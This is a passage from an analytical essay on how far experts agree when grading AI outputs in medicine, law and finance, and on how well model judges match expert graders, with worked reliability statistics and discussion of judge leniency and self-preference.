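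These accountants hadn't written the tasks or the marking criteria, whereas the experts in EuroExec wrote their own requirements and met nearly all of them. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but the accountants' 37% suggests how badly competent people can do on criteria they haven't seen.

The low score also reflects how Mercor built the tasks. The task writers originally designed them to defeat AI models and included requirements that are easy to miss and that affect one another. If an accountant overlooks one unpaid bill, the figures for expenses, profit, tax and money owed to suppliers will all be wrong. In a table of five figures, that oversight reduces the score to 20%. The task writers expected a junior accountant to score about 30% and a mid-level one about 55%.

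Barton adds that participants had no colleagues to ask and no knowledge of the company, and that the tasks tested detailed searching and instruction following, at which models excel. The trial is good evidence that Claude Opus 5 does this kind of work faster and more accurately than these accountants. It provides little evidence about advising a client, where there is no table of correct numbers, and the score doesn't measure whether the model or the accountants could justify their figures to an auditor.

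### What a developer or a hospital can learn

A hospital choosing between two products can run both on its own cases and have its own doctors compare the results. This answers the hospital's question fairly directly, and it can reveal strengths and faults that a rubric would miss, as the attorneys' choices did in JudgmentBench. At GDPval's average of 109 minutes per review, however, 380 comparisons would take about 690 hours, although a short clinical summary would take far less time to judge.

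A rubric is more useful to a developer than a blind comparison because a result such as "leaves out the kidney warning in a third of cases" identifies a fault to fix, unlike "wins 47% of comparisons". Once experts have written the rubric, the developer can apply it to each new version, whereas a new comparison needs new judgements. Rubric scores also don't depend on the choice of a rival model. A comparison win can become outdated, since a model that beat GPT-4o in 2025 may be well behind the models a hospital could buy today.

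Comparisons would be more informative if graders also marked any false statements and said whether each answer is safe to use before choosing between them. Bokov and colleagues describe a blinded evaluation from 2026, covering 685 clinical questions, that recorded fabricated medical facts.

Graders can also judge the likely consequences of an answer. Sellergren and colleagues had experts compare MedGemma's chest X-ray reports with the originals. The experts rated the model's report as equal or better for 68% of normal X-rays and 49% of abnormal ones, but thought 81% of its reports would lead to the same clinical decision as the original or a better one. Many of the reports rated worse must therefore have had faults that wouldn't affect the patient's care. A hospital should examine the remaining 19% first.

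## Studies of how far experts agree with one another

A rubric score or a win rate depends partly on who did the grading. If two doctors would mark the same answers about gout differently, a model's score reflects which doctor graded it as well as the quality of its advice. Researchers can measure how much experts differ by having several of them judge the same responses independently.

### Physicians' marks on HealthBench

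To check HealthBench's grading, OpenAI had physicians mark whether responses met particular criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these marks, made by 186 physicians and covering 34 criteria. Physicians disagreed about whether the response met the criterion in 22.5% of response-criterion pairs.

Physicians marked "met" 77.0% of the time. If every case had two graders, as 94.1% did, both physicians would have marked "met" on about 66% of cases and "not met" on about 12%, and they would have split on the rest. When one physician marked a criterion as not met, the other therefore agreed only about half the time. The raw agreement of 77.5% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.36. A split between two graders has no majority, so it is impossible to tell from the marks which physician's judgment was unusual.

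*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports similar raw agreement between two physicians (75.6% of 911 items) but a higher kappa (0.51), because "met" and "not met" were about equally common. Across 78 cases, the physicians' disagreements made their scores for the same response differ by an average of 0.235, on a scale where full marks are 1.

### Splitting up the variance

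Variance measures how widely marks spread around their average. Borgohain and Mariathas calculate it by counting "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0. A variance decomposition then divides the spread among its possible sources. Part of the spread comes from differences between physicians if some mark "met" much more often than others, and part comes from differences between criteria if some are easier to meet.

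| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Left over | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physicians' share of the disagreement is small because few of them were consistently strict or lenient. Removing the marks of seven outliers reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points, so a developer would gain little by replacing the harshest graders.

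Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to two kinds of noise. Pattern noise is how an individual physician reacts to a specific case. For example, a doctor who once saw naproxen destroy a patient's kidneys is strict about that drug but relaxed about others. Occasion noise is variation within one physician, who might mark the same response differently after a long shift.

However, the remainder must also contain real differences between responses, because the analysis has no separate term for the response. For example, if two physicians both give "met" to a response that warns about naproxen and "not met" to one that doesn't, the difference between those marks is counted in the remainder even though the physicians agree.

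The split rate gives a rough estimate of how much of the 81.8% is disagreement. When two physicians split, their marks are 1 and 0, which have a variance of 0.5. Splits on 22.5% of cases therefore contribute about 0.225 × 0.5 = 0.11, or 62% of the total variance. Subtracting the 2.4% for general strictness leaves about 60 of the 81.8 percentage points as disagreement. The other 22 or so reflect differences between responses that both physicians noticed.

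No physician here graded the same case twice, so pattern noise cannot be separated from occasion noise. Evidence from pathology suggests that occasion noise can be large. According to figures cited in *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, pathologists who re-read a biopsy after six months gave the same diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer but only 53% of the time for atypia (abnormal but non-cancerous cells).

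### Missing facts and borderline answers

A separate group of physicians had labelled some HealthBench questions by the kind of uncertainty they involve. Disagreement was much more common when the question lacked context or was ambiguous.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

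The odds of disagreement are the share of cases with disagreement divided by the share without it. They are 28.0/72.0 = 0.39 for the last group and 13.2/86.8 = 0.15 for the first group, so missing information multiplied the odds by 2.55. Real medical uncertainty left the odds almost unchanged (odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25).

Suppose a question about gout doesn't mention the patient's kidneys, and the model recommends naproxen. One physician might assume the patient is healthy and accept the advice, while another might imagine a 74-year-old and reject it. If the patient is known to have weak kidneys but the evidence on treatment is unsettled, both may agree that the response should include that uncertainty.

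Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that filling gaps in the questions could reduce disagreement. That seems worth trying, but they did not test the same question with and without a missing fact, so other features of the questions they compared may explain part of the difference. The labels also account for only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would probably remain.

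Disagreement also peaked on borderline responses. Physicians split on 38.5% of cases where fewer than half of the response's marks were "met", but on only 1.9% where more than 94% were. Some of this difference is arithmetic, because a response that almost always gets "met" leaves little room for a split. When Borgohain and Mariathas left the case out of the response's average, the pattern remained but explained 3.0% of the variation instead of 8.3%. These figures mainly show that physicians agree about good responses. The claim that they also agree about clearly bad ones is based on the shape of a fitted curve.

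Little else helped predict disagreement. It did not differ clearly between medical specialties, and a program that compared the texts' meanings predicted it no better than chance. Physicians disagreed as often within their own specialty as outside it, but this was a weak test because Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded.

### Disagreement in ordinary professional work

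Experts also disagree when no AI is involved. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) had 115 US pathologists each read 60 biopsies and compared their diagnoses with those of a three-expert panel. The diagnoses matched 75.3% of the time overall, 96% for invasive cancer and 48% for atypia. As on HealthBench, agreement was much lower on borderline cases than on clear ones.

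The panel's three members were unanimous on only 75% of the biopsies before they discussed the cases. The study probably overstates disagreement in everyday practice, because Elmore and colleagues deliberately chose difficult specimens, as AHRQ PSNet's *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens* points out. The pathologists also saw only one slide per case and couldn't consult a colleague.

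Agreement on psychiatric diagnoses varies even more. In *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013), two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions. Kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, 0.28 for major depression, and about 0 for a proposed diagnosis of mixed anxiety and depression. It also varied by site, and for bipolar I disorder it was 0.73 at one site and 0.27 at another. The HealthBench kappa of about 0.36 falls within this range, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

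*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) measured how far experts agree when appraising research. Three experts answered questions about each of 24 papers on whether a virus causes breast cancer. At least two of the three chose the same option on 92% of multiple-choice questions, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.34. The paper treats alpha as misleading and replaces it with its own measures of agreement. But the 92% figure also overstates agreement, because many matches would occur by chance. If three people picked at random from four options, at least two would match 62.5% of the time, and on a yes-or-no question at least two always match. More reassuringly, the experts directly contradicted each other on only 1.2% of the questions.

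The experts' written answers differed more, especially on the strengths and limitations of a paper's methods. They mostly made different but compatible points, so the combined answer was fuller than any one expert's. A benchmark that uses one expert's answer as its reference may therefore penalise a model for making a point that another expert would have made.

### Lawyers and exam markers

Legal experts have agreed fairly well when marking exam answers. To check the grading of LEXam, Fan and colleagues had three legal experts independently score 50 answers on a scale of 0 to 10. The experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.70. For *GreekBarBench* (2025), two licensed lawyers marked answers to 87 Greek bar-exam questions on facts, cited articles and analysis, and their agreement had an alpha of 0.74.

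Agreement was lower on a task closer to legal advice. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three people with legal training judged whether technical documents complied with the EU's AI Act. The paper describes their agreement as moderate but "too low for drawing strong conclusions".

Exams may be easier to mark because examiners agree on what a good answer contains. But agreement also depends on how much the answers differ in quality, as a French study of diagnosis shows. In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026) had two physicians give a score out of 18 to each of five models' responses to 180 cases. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that reflects differences between responses.

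| Model | Median score | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 8–9 | 0.82–0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 16–17 | 0.56–0.61 |
| o3 | 18 | 0.15–0.22 |

The physicians may have graded o3 just as carefully but agreed less because its responses varied less in quality. If each physician's errors have a variance of 1 and the responses' true scores have a variance of 4, the intraclass correlation is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.80. If nearly every response is excellent and the true scores have a variance of only 0.25, the same errors give a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.20. As models improve, graders will therefore appear less reliable unless the tasks become harder. The Greek lawyers' high alpha may partly reflect the range of models they graded, one of which did so badly that the researchers replaced it.

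Agreement also varied between criteria. In the study by Bazoge and colleagues, kappa averaged 0.61 for the final diagnosis but 0.12 for whether the response considered suitable alternatives. Exams already measure the final answer, so people need expert review most for other qualities, and it seems least reliable on some of them.

### Experts who apply different standards

Some disagreements reflect different views of what a good answer is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 model responses about mental health on eight qualities, using scales of 1 to 5. Although they had trained together for 90 minutes beforehand, their intraclass correlations still ranged from only 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly the response acknowledged the limits of an AI) to 0.295 for active listening.

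On boundaries, one psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2, while another gave 3, 4 or 5. According to interviews, they differed because the first wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, while the second was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. But a steady gap between graders is also enough to produce a negative alpha. If one grader gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, alpha would be strongly negative even though neither had ranked any response above another.

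These results seem to conflict with those from HealthBench, where the identity of the physician accounted for 2.4% of the variance. This is probably because HealthBench's physicians gave a yes or no on a written criterion, while the psychiatrists had to decide for themselves what a response needed to earn each score on a scale. A criterion such as "Reminds the user that it is an AI" would probably have removed most of the psychiatrists' disagreement about boundaries, but only because its author had already chosen the strict psychiatrist's standard.

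### What more graders buy

A simple way to reduce the effect of individual errors is to average several graders. Borgohain and Mariathas quote an intraclass correlation of 0.43 between clinicians in MedHELM, a set of medical tests. This means that 43% of the variance reflects differences between responses and 57% comes from the individual grader. Averaging two independent graders leaves the 43 unchanged but halves the 57, so the reliability of their average is 43/(43 + 28.5) = 0.60. In general, if r is the reliability of one grader and k is the number of graders:

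reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The table applies this formula to the MedHELM clinicians and to the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues, whose overall reliability was 0.27.

| Graders | Clinicians | Psychiatrists, overall | Psychiatrists, boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
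| 10 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.49 |

The second clinician adds 0.17, but going from five clinicians to ten adds only 0.09 and doubles the cost. A developer comparing two models may do better to spend the money on more questions, because individual errors also average out across questions. Extra graders are more useful when the verdict on a single response matters, for example when deciding whether a piece of advice is dangerous.

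Published reliabilities for averaged ratings can be too high. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) reports reliabilities of 0.20 to 0.26 for a single expert on most ratings of simulated counselling sessions, and 0.79 to 0.84 for the experts' average rating. Each session had 8 to 10 raters, and for nine raters the Spearman–Brown formula gives only 0.69 to 0.76. The paper cautions that its figures for averages summarise an incomplete set of ratings and don't directly measure the reliability of each session's mean score.

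Averaging can't remove a bias that the graders share. Suppose three general practitioners give the dangerous gout answer 7, 8 and 9 out of 10 because none of them knows that naproxen can damage weak kidneys. Adding thirty more doctors with the same gap would make the average more stable, but it would still be about 8, while a kidney specialist might give the answer a 2. The formula would count the shared error as reliability because it measures only whether graders agree.

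The two physicians in the study by Bazoge and colleagues were general practitioners of the same age, with similar training and a shared interest in language models. Bazoge and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity made the physicians' standards consistent but may have left out specialists' views. Graders with different backgrounds might agree less, but their average score could still be more valid.

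### One agreed label or several

Many benchmarks need a single label for each response, so researchers often adjudicate disagreements. This makes sense when one expert has missed something. For example, if a doctor overlooks the sentence that warns about naproxen, a colleague can point to it. Discussion can also preserve a correct minority view. If only one of three doctors notices a tenfold overdose, a majority vote would discard the most important judgment.

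*Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* shows that discussion can have mixed results. Thirteen expert breast pathologists voted on whether atypia was present in ten difficult biopsies, discussed the biopsies at two meetings, and then voted again, though not all of them took part in the second vote.

| Biopsy | Votes before (present–absent) | Votes after (present–absent) |
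|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9–4 | 11–0 |
| 7 | 10–3 | 3–6 |
| 10 | 7–6 | 5–4 |

Discussion settled biopsy 5, reversed the verdict on biopsy 7 and left the experts almost evenly split on biopsy 10. An adjudicated label for biopsy 7 would hide the fact that most of the experts had first said the opposite. The votes alone don't show whether the reversal corrected a mistake or a few persuasive colleagues swayed the group.

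Jafari and colleagues argue against adjudicating disagreements like the one over boundaries. Their psychiatrists had understood the instructions, so more training would not help, and longer discussion might only produce conformity. To agree on one label, an expert would have to give up a defensible view of good care. Averaging the ratings would not help either, because a 3 for boundaries would match neither the strict psychiatrist's standard nor the lenient one's. Jafari and colleagues instead propose that experts state their approach before grading and that researchers keep each expert's ratings separate.

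Disagreement can also be useful. Jafari and colleagues suggest treating it as a sign that a human should review similar responses once a system is in use. The psychiatrists' ratings differed most on responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, where a wrong label could do great harm. Borgohain and Mariathas point out that if a benchmark keeps every physician's mark, its users can tell whether a model was wrong or agreed with a minority of physicians. On HealthBench, for example, responses met about 66% of criteria if both physicians had to agree and about 88% if either was enough, a range more informative to a hospital than the average of 77%.

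Adjudication is most justified when experts disagree about facts, such as whether a response gives the right dose, and least justified when they disagree about professional values, such as how cautious the response should be. In both cases, researchers can keep the original marks with very little extra effort.

Without the original marks, adjudication can also make graders look more reliable than they are. In *JHealthBench-L*, the two physicians agreed with each other at a macro-F1 of about 0.75. Their agreement with the adjudicated labels was higher, at 0.86 and 0.90, partly because their own marks helped determine those labels. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) avoids this by comparing each of three physicians with a reference based only on the other two. If those two disagree, a fourth physician decides.

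### High agreement on narrow questions

Researchers can nearly always raise agreement by asking a narrower question. Almost any two doctors would agree on whether a response contains the word "prednisolone", but a hospital wants to know whether the response justifies giving the drug to a particular patient, and they might well disagree on that.

*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) breaks legal answers into small units of information. When lawyers graded each unit instead of giving the whole answer a mark out of five, their agreement on correctness improved by 11%. This is useful for measuring correctness, but an answer made up entirely of correct statements can still fail as an argument. Likewise, Lee and colleagues didn't ask the lawyers who agreed closely on LEGIT to judge the overall quality of the reasoning.

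*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* makes the same point about diagnosis. Clinicians can reliably agree that a patient has a fever, but diagnosing by fever alone would group together people with very different diseases.

Agreement may also be high because the responses are nearly all alike. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated a model's summaries of legal issues from 1 to 5. They gave the same rating for legal language 89.3% of the time, but their averages were 4.89 and 4.79, so most summaries got a 5. In the Human Rights Court study by Raina and colleagues, the law students agreed 97% of the time on whether a response contained a given step of the legal test, yet kappa was only 0.14 because hardly any steps were missing. Neither figure shows how well the students would have spotted a missing step, which the researchers could have tested by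 removing steps from some responses.

### What a report of expert review should disclose

Readers often can't judge a panel's reliability because the report doesn't describe the panel. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) notes that many studies of legal language processing use a single annotator or don't report agreement. The table lists the information a reader needs to make that judgment.

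| What to disclose | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The experts' qualifications, specialties and ties to the developer | Experts with similar backgrounds may share a bias, and employees may favour their company's model. |
| The number of experts, and how many graded each response | HealthBench had 186 physicians in this analysis, but usually only two per case. |
| Whether the experts knew who wrote the responses, saw one another's marks or had written the criteria | Each of these can affect their marks or make their agreement look independent when it isn't. |
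| The full instructions, scale and training | Two careful experts may interpret "clear boundaries" differently. |
| Agreement on each criterion before any discussion, with the name of the statistic | A good overall figure can hide poor agreement on reasoning or safety. |
| How the researchers settled disagreements | An adjudicated label may reflect one person's view. |

Elmore and colleagues set a good example of reporting. They report how many pathologists they invited, how many declined and how many finished, along with the participants' experience and weekly caseload. They state what the pathologists saw and that they worked without knowing one another's diagnoses. They also publish the diagnoses each panel member made before the discussion, so readers can see how uncertain the reference was.

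The choice of agreement statistic can change the result considerably. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of how to grade clinical answers, reports Randolph's kappa, which assumes that graders who guess would use every category equally often. If two graders agree on 80 of 100 criteria and each mark "met" 80% of the time, their Cohen's kappa is 0.375, but their Randolph's kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. *CQA-Eval* also merges a five-point scale into three points before it calculates agreement, so some differences between graders no longer count. Both choices are defensible, and *CQA-Eval* explains them, but a reader who saw only "kappa = 0.60", without the name of the statistic, might think the graders much more reliable than a reader who saw 0.375. Publishing the individual marks would let readers calculate either figure.

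## Tests of model judges against experts

Experts rarely grade every new model on a benchmark as large as PRBench, so a published rubric score is only as reliable as the model judge that assigned it.

Researchers test a model judge by having it and a group of experts separately mark the same responses. They calculate how well the judge agrees with the experts and how well the experts agree with one another. They need the second figure because a judge cannot agree perfectly with experts who disagree among themselves.

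Suppose two doctors mark whether answers about gout meet a set of criteria. Each departs from the mark most of their colleagues would give on 12% of the criteria, independently of the other. They agree on 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of criteria. A judge that erred as often, and independently, would also agree with each doctor 79% of the time, while a judge that always gave the colleagues' mark would agree 88% of the time. If half the criteria are met, the kappas for these two agreement rates are about 0.58 and 0.76. A judge that agrees with the doctors as often as they agree with each other is therefore about as error-prone as another doctor, and a more accurate judge would agree with them more often.

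When many doctors share the marking, their errors partly cancel because they vary from person to person, whereas a single model judge repeats its errors across the whole benchmark.

### Judges that did about as well as another expert

Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three candidate judges mark responses by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 PRBench tasks. *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 medical cases with 30 criteria each, compared judges with two groups of physicians on 82,500 marks. *MedHELM* (2025) compared the average rating of a jury of models with clinicians' ratings.

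| Source | Judge | Statistic | Judge with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Kappa | 0.605 | 0.589 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | o4-mini | Kappa | 0.603 | 0.589 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Kappa | 0.535 | 0.589 |
| *ClinConsensus* | GPT-5.1 | Macro-F1 | 0.759 | 0.772 |
| *ClinConsensus* | Qwen3-8B | Macro-F1 | 0.777 | 0.772 |
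| *ClinConsensus* | Qwen3-8B, trained on physicians' marks | Macro-F1 | 0.826 | 0.772 |
| *MedHELM* | Jury of models | Intraclass correlation | 0.47 | 0.43 |

On PRBench, the two best judges did about as well as the experts, scoring slightly higher on kappa and slightly lower on macro-F1 (0.80 against 0.81). Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it was cheaper. They pooled the marks for GPT-5's and Claude's responses, so the figures don't show whether o4-mini, an OpenAI model like GPT-5, marked GPT-5 more leniently than Claude.

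In *ClinConsensus*, a small model trained on about 52,000 marks from physicians was a better judge than the much more capable GPT-5.1. It also agreed with the physicians more closely than they agreed with each other, which is possible because a judge trained on many people's marks can learn what those people have in common. The test responses came from 11 models whose responses were not used in training. But the training and test responses all seem to come from the same 250 cases, so the judge was probably trained on the same criteria it was tested on. Its advantage might shrink on new cases.

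The *MedHELM* comparison favours the jury because it compares the jury with the average of at least two clinicians, which is steadier than one clinician's rating. The 0.43 for clinicians comes from comparing individual clinicians in pairs. By a rough calculation, a third clinician compared with the average of two others would get about 0.51, slightly better than the jury. The 0.43 is the reliability of two clinicians' average rating, and a single clinician's rating would have a reliability of about 0.27.

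Ismail and colleagues report that HealthBench's grader had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against physicians and did better than the average physician in five of the benchmark's seven themes. Random marking would have a macro-F1 of about 0.50.

Ismail and colleagues reported the highest agreement in a study published in July 2026. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each marked 552 criteria and agreed with the clinicians on 92.8%, 93.7% and 94.6% of them, respectively. The study doesn't report kappa, but if the judges marked 38% of the criteria as met, as the clinicians did, agreement by chance would be about 53% and the kappas would be between 0.85 and 0.89.

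These figures are probably too high, because the clinicians' marks were not independent of the judges'. Whenever at least two of the three judges disagreed with the clinician, the criterion went back to the clinician, who could change the mark. Suppose a judge and a clinician first disagree on 60 of the 552 criteria, so they agree on 89%. If the clinician then changes 30 of those marks to match the judge's, agreement rises to 95%, although the judge is no better. The changes may well be corrections, since experts overlook things, but clinicians were not asked to review criteria on which they and the judges had made the same mistake.

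### Judges that did worse

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists choose between responses by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo to 25 questions in their own field. GPT-4, a judge now several generations old, agreed with the experts on 64% of the dietetics questions and 60% of the mental health questions. The experts agreed with one another 75% and 72% of the time. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with them by four percentage points in each field.

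Tossing a coin would give 50% agreement, so the judge's 60% was not far above chance. Its shortfall against the experts is less certain because the sample is small. The percentages move in steps of four points, which suggests they are shares of the 25 questions. If so, the 95% confidence interval around 60% runs from about 41% to 77%.

The written reasons for the choices are more informative. One psychologist called a response harmful because it told someone what disorder they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. The judge tended to miss such faults. Its reasons mostly repeated details from the responses and noted that they followed the instructions.

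Later model judges still have trouble with some qualities. Bokov and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Williams and colleagues compared five judges with clinicians on eleven criteria. Even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of the criteria. Bokov and colleagues also cite a study of real cases in which the ratings of more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI evaluators.

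They then tried to improve a judge, GPT-OSS-120B, one criterion at a time. Six physicians rated model-written medical second opinions from 0 to 3. For each criterion, they used a search program to look for the extra instruction that brought the judge's ratings closest to the physicians'. The table shows the judge's average error in points on cases kept out of the search.

| Criterion | Best starting instruction | Best instruction found |
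|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the facts of the case | 1.22 | 0.63 |
| Treatment plan | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Coherence of the reasoning | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Safety | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Final conclusion | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Better instructions halved the judge's error on facts but did not reduce its error on the coherence of the reasoning, and its error on safety grew slightly. Its error on the final conclusion was so large that giving every conclusion 1.5 points would have been more accurate, since that score could never be wrong by more than 1.5. However, the published errors may include a penalty for responses that the judge failed to score. The overall average error of 0.78 points does not show these differences.

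### Why the figures can't be ranked

The studies are hard to compare, partly because they use different statistics. In *LEXRUBRIC*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had three legal experts mark six models' responses to 50 questions on Chinese law. Their judge, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with each expert on 79.4% of the criteria on average, with a kappa of 0.589. It seems poor if the 79.4% is compared with the 94.6% in the study by Ismail and colleagues, but about as good as any if the 0.589 is compared with PRBench's 0.60.

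Agreement also depends on what the judge has to decide. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* compared a model judge with a senior and a junior ophthalmologist on 640 answers to patients' questions about their eyes.

| Quality | Judge and senior (kappa) | Junior and senior (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.788 | 0.664 |
| Completeness | 0.436 | 0.572 |

The judge was closer to the senior doctor than the junior doctor was on accuracy, but further away on completeness. To judge completeness, a grader has to think of what a good answer would have included, which can't be read from the answer itself. *Artificial Authority*, a review of model judges in healthcare, likewise finds that their judgments are close to clinicians' when the task is defined by observable properties. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, for example, a judge sorted answers to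 questions about surgery into four clearly defined classes and matched physicians 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.852.

Nearly perfect agreement with experts may cover only part of the task. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether models give in to pressure from simulated emergency patients. Two physicians and a panel of three model judges classified the same 95 conversations. The panel's kappa with the two physicians was 0.957 and 0.936 on whether the model gave in. But the physicians classed 5.3% and 10.5% of the conversations as avoidance, a label the panel never used. The panel also classed more conversations as appropriate rejection than either physician did, so evasive models would have looked better than they were.

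Agreement also depends on which expert answers the judge is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies in which raw agreement between judges and experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.96, with a median of 0.83. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. When experts split on a yes-or-no question, either answer matches at least one of them, so the first measure counts any answer to these hard questions as agreement.

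Some tests compare average scores instead of measuring agreement on individual responses. *MEDIC* (2024) compared three judges with one clinician on 73 questions, found only small differences between their average scores on a scale of 1 to 5, and took this as confirmation that the judges are reliable. But if the clinician rated two answers 1 and 5 and a judge rated them 5 and 1, their averages would be identical. Comparing averages can therefore detect a judge that is too generous overall, but not one that prefers the wrong answers.

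### What a rubric adds

*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the same judge with and without a rubric. Its 25 tasks include building a spreadsheet to assess the purchase of a company. Experts attempted ten of the tasks and took more than 18 hours on average. Human graders used detailed rubrics to score the spreadsheets that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and the experts built for these ten tasks.

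The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one version, it gave an overall score from 0 to 100, following a short guide by someone without financial expertise. In the other, it worked through the expert's rubric one category at a time. The correlation with the human scores was 0.204 without the rubric and 0.627 with it. Based on the squares of these correlations, the judge's scores accounted for about 4% of the variation in the human scores without the rubric and 39% with it.

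The judge received better criteria and also split its work into smaller steps, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. The correlations are also imprecise. If they rest on the 20 model-made spreadsheets that humans graded, the 95% confidence interval for the second is about 0.26 to 0.84. Still, the direction of the change is consistent with MedThink-Bench, where a judge with an expert's rationale did far better than one without it.

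The human graders' scores correlated with one another at 0.986, so disagreement between them can't explain why the judge's scores correlated with theirs at only 0.627. An analyst guided the graders and checked their scorecards, which may have raised their agreement, but the gap is very large. On PRBench, by contrast, a model judge's agreement with the experts, a kappa of 0.60, was as high as the experts' agreement with one another.

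A correlation also does not measure whether a judge's scores are too high overall. Krumdick and colleagues found that the judge consistently overrated the models' work, even with the rubric. Over all 25 tasks, it gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% and Opus 4.6 an average of 83.0%. Human graders scored ten of the tasks and gave GPT-5.4 an average of 70.9%, Opus 4.6 61.8%, and the human experts 77.2%. An investment bank that compared the judge's 87.5% with the experts' 77.2% would conclude that GPT-5.4 outperforms professionals, although the human graders scored it lower than the experts.

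### Lenient and strict judges

Two model judges can agree with experts equally often but give very different scores. Suppose an expert marks 60 of 100 criteria as met, and two judges each disagree with the expert on 20. One judge wrongly passes 10 and wrongly fails 10, so its total is still 60. The other wrongly passes all 20 of the criteria it disagrees on, so its total is 80.

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four model judges and two clinicians assessed whether 50 responses to medical questions dealt appropriately with uncertainty. All four judges passed more responses than the stricter clinician did. The extra passes were concentrated in cases where the question lacked the clinical information needed to settle the answer. This is worrying because the judges may miss mistakes such as recommending naproxen without asking about the patient's kidneys.

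Other judges are too strict. In *ClinConsensus*, GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. The benchmark's developers nevertheless made GPT-5.1 their main grader, partly because its strictness gives conservative scores. They point out that rankings change less than scores do. When the trained judge replaced GPT-5.1, four of the top five models stayed in the top five.

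GPT-5.1's strictness is a problem for the benchmark's main score, which gives a response no credit unless it meets at least 10 of its 30 criteria. The developers chose that threshold because physicians' own answers met about 10 criteria on average, but those answers were marked by other physicians, who are more lenient than GPT-5.1. A model's answer that physicians would credit with 13 criteria might get only 9 from GPT-5.1 and therefore score nothing.

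Model judges are sometimes too lenient and sometimes too harsh, so a developer can't correct their scores by subtracting a fixed amount from each one. The developer has to measure the size and direction of the error for each judge and task.

### Preference for a judge's own family, and for length

A model judge may favour its own responses or those of related models. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had three models repeat medical specialists' blind comparisons of AI tools, and measured how closely the models' rankings matched the specialists'.

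| Judge | Average correlation with the specialists' rankings (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 |

GPT-5.5 rated its own answers so favourably, especially for accuracy and usefulness, that its rankings correlated slightly negatively with the specialists'. This happened even though the names were hidden and the order was random, so blinding doesn't prevent the problem. A judge may favour a familiar style, or it may share the mistakes of the model that wrote the answer. If a model has wrongly learned that naproxen is safe for people with weak kidneys, it will both give that advice and rate it highly. A rubric that names the danger would correct the shared mistake but not the preference for a familiar style. The judges generally agreed with the specialists on which tool was best, but gave it a wider lead.

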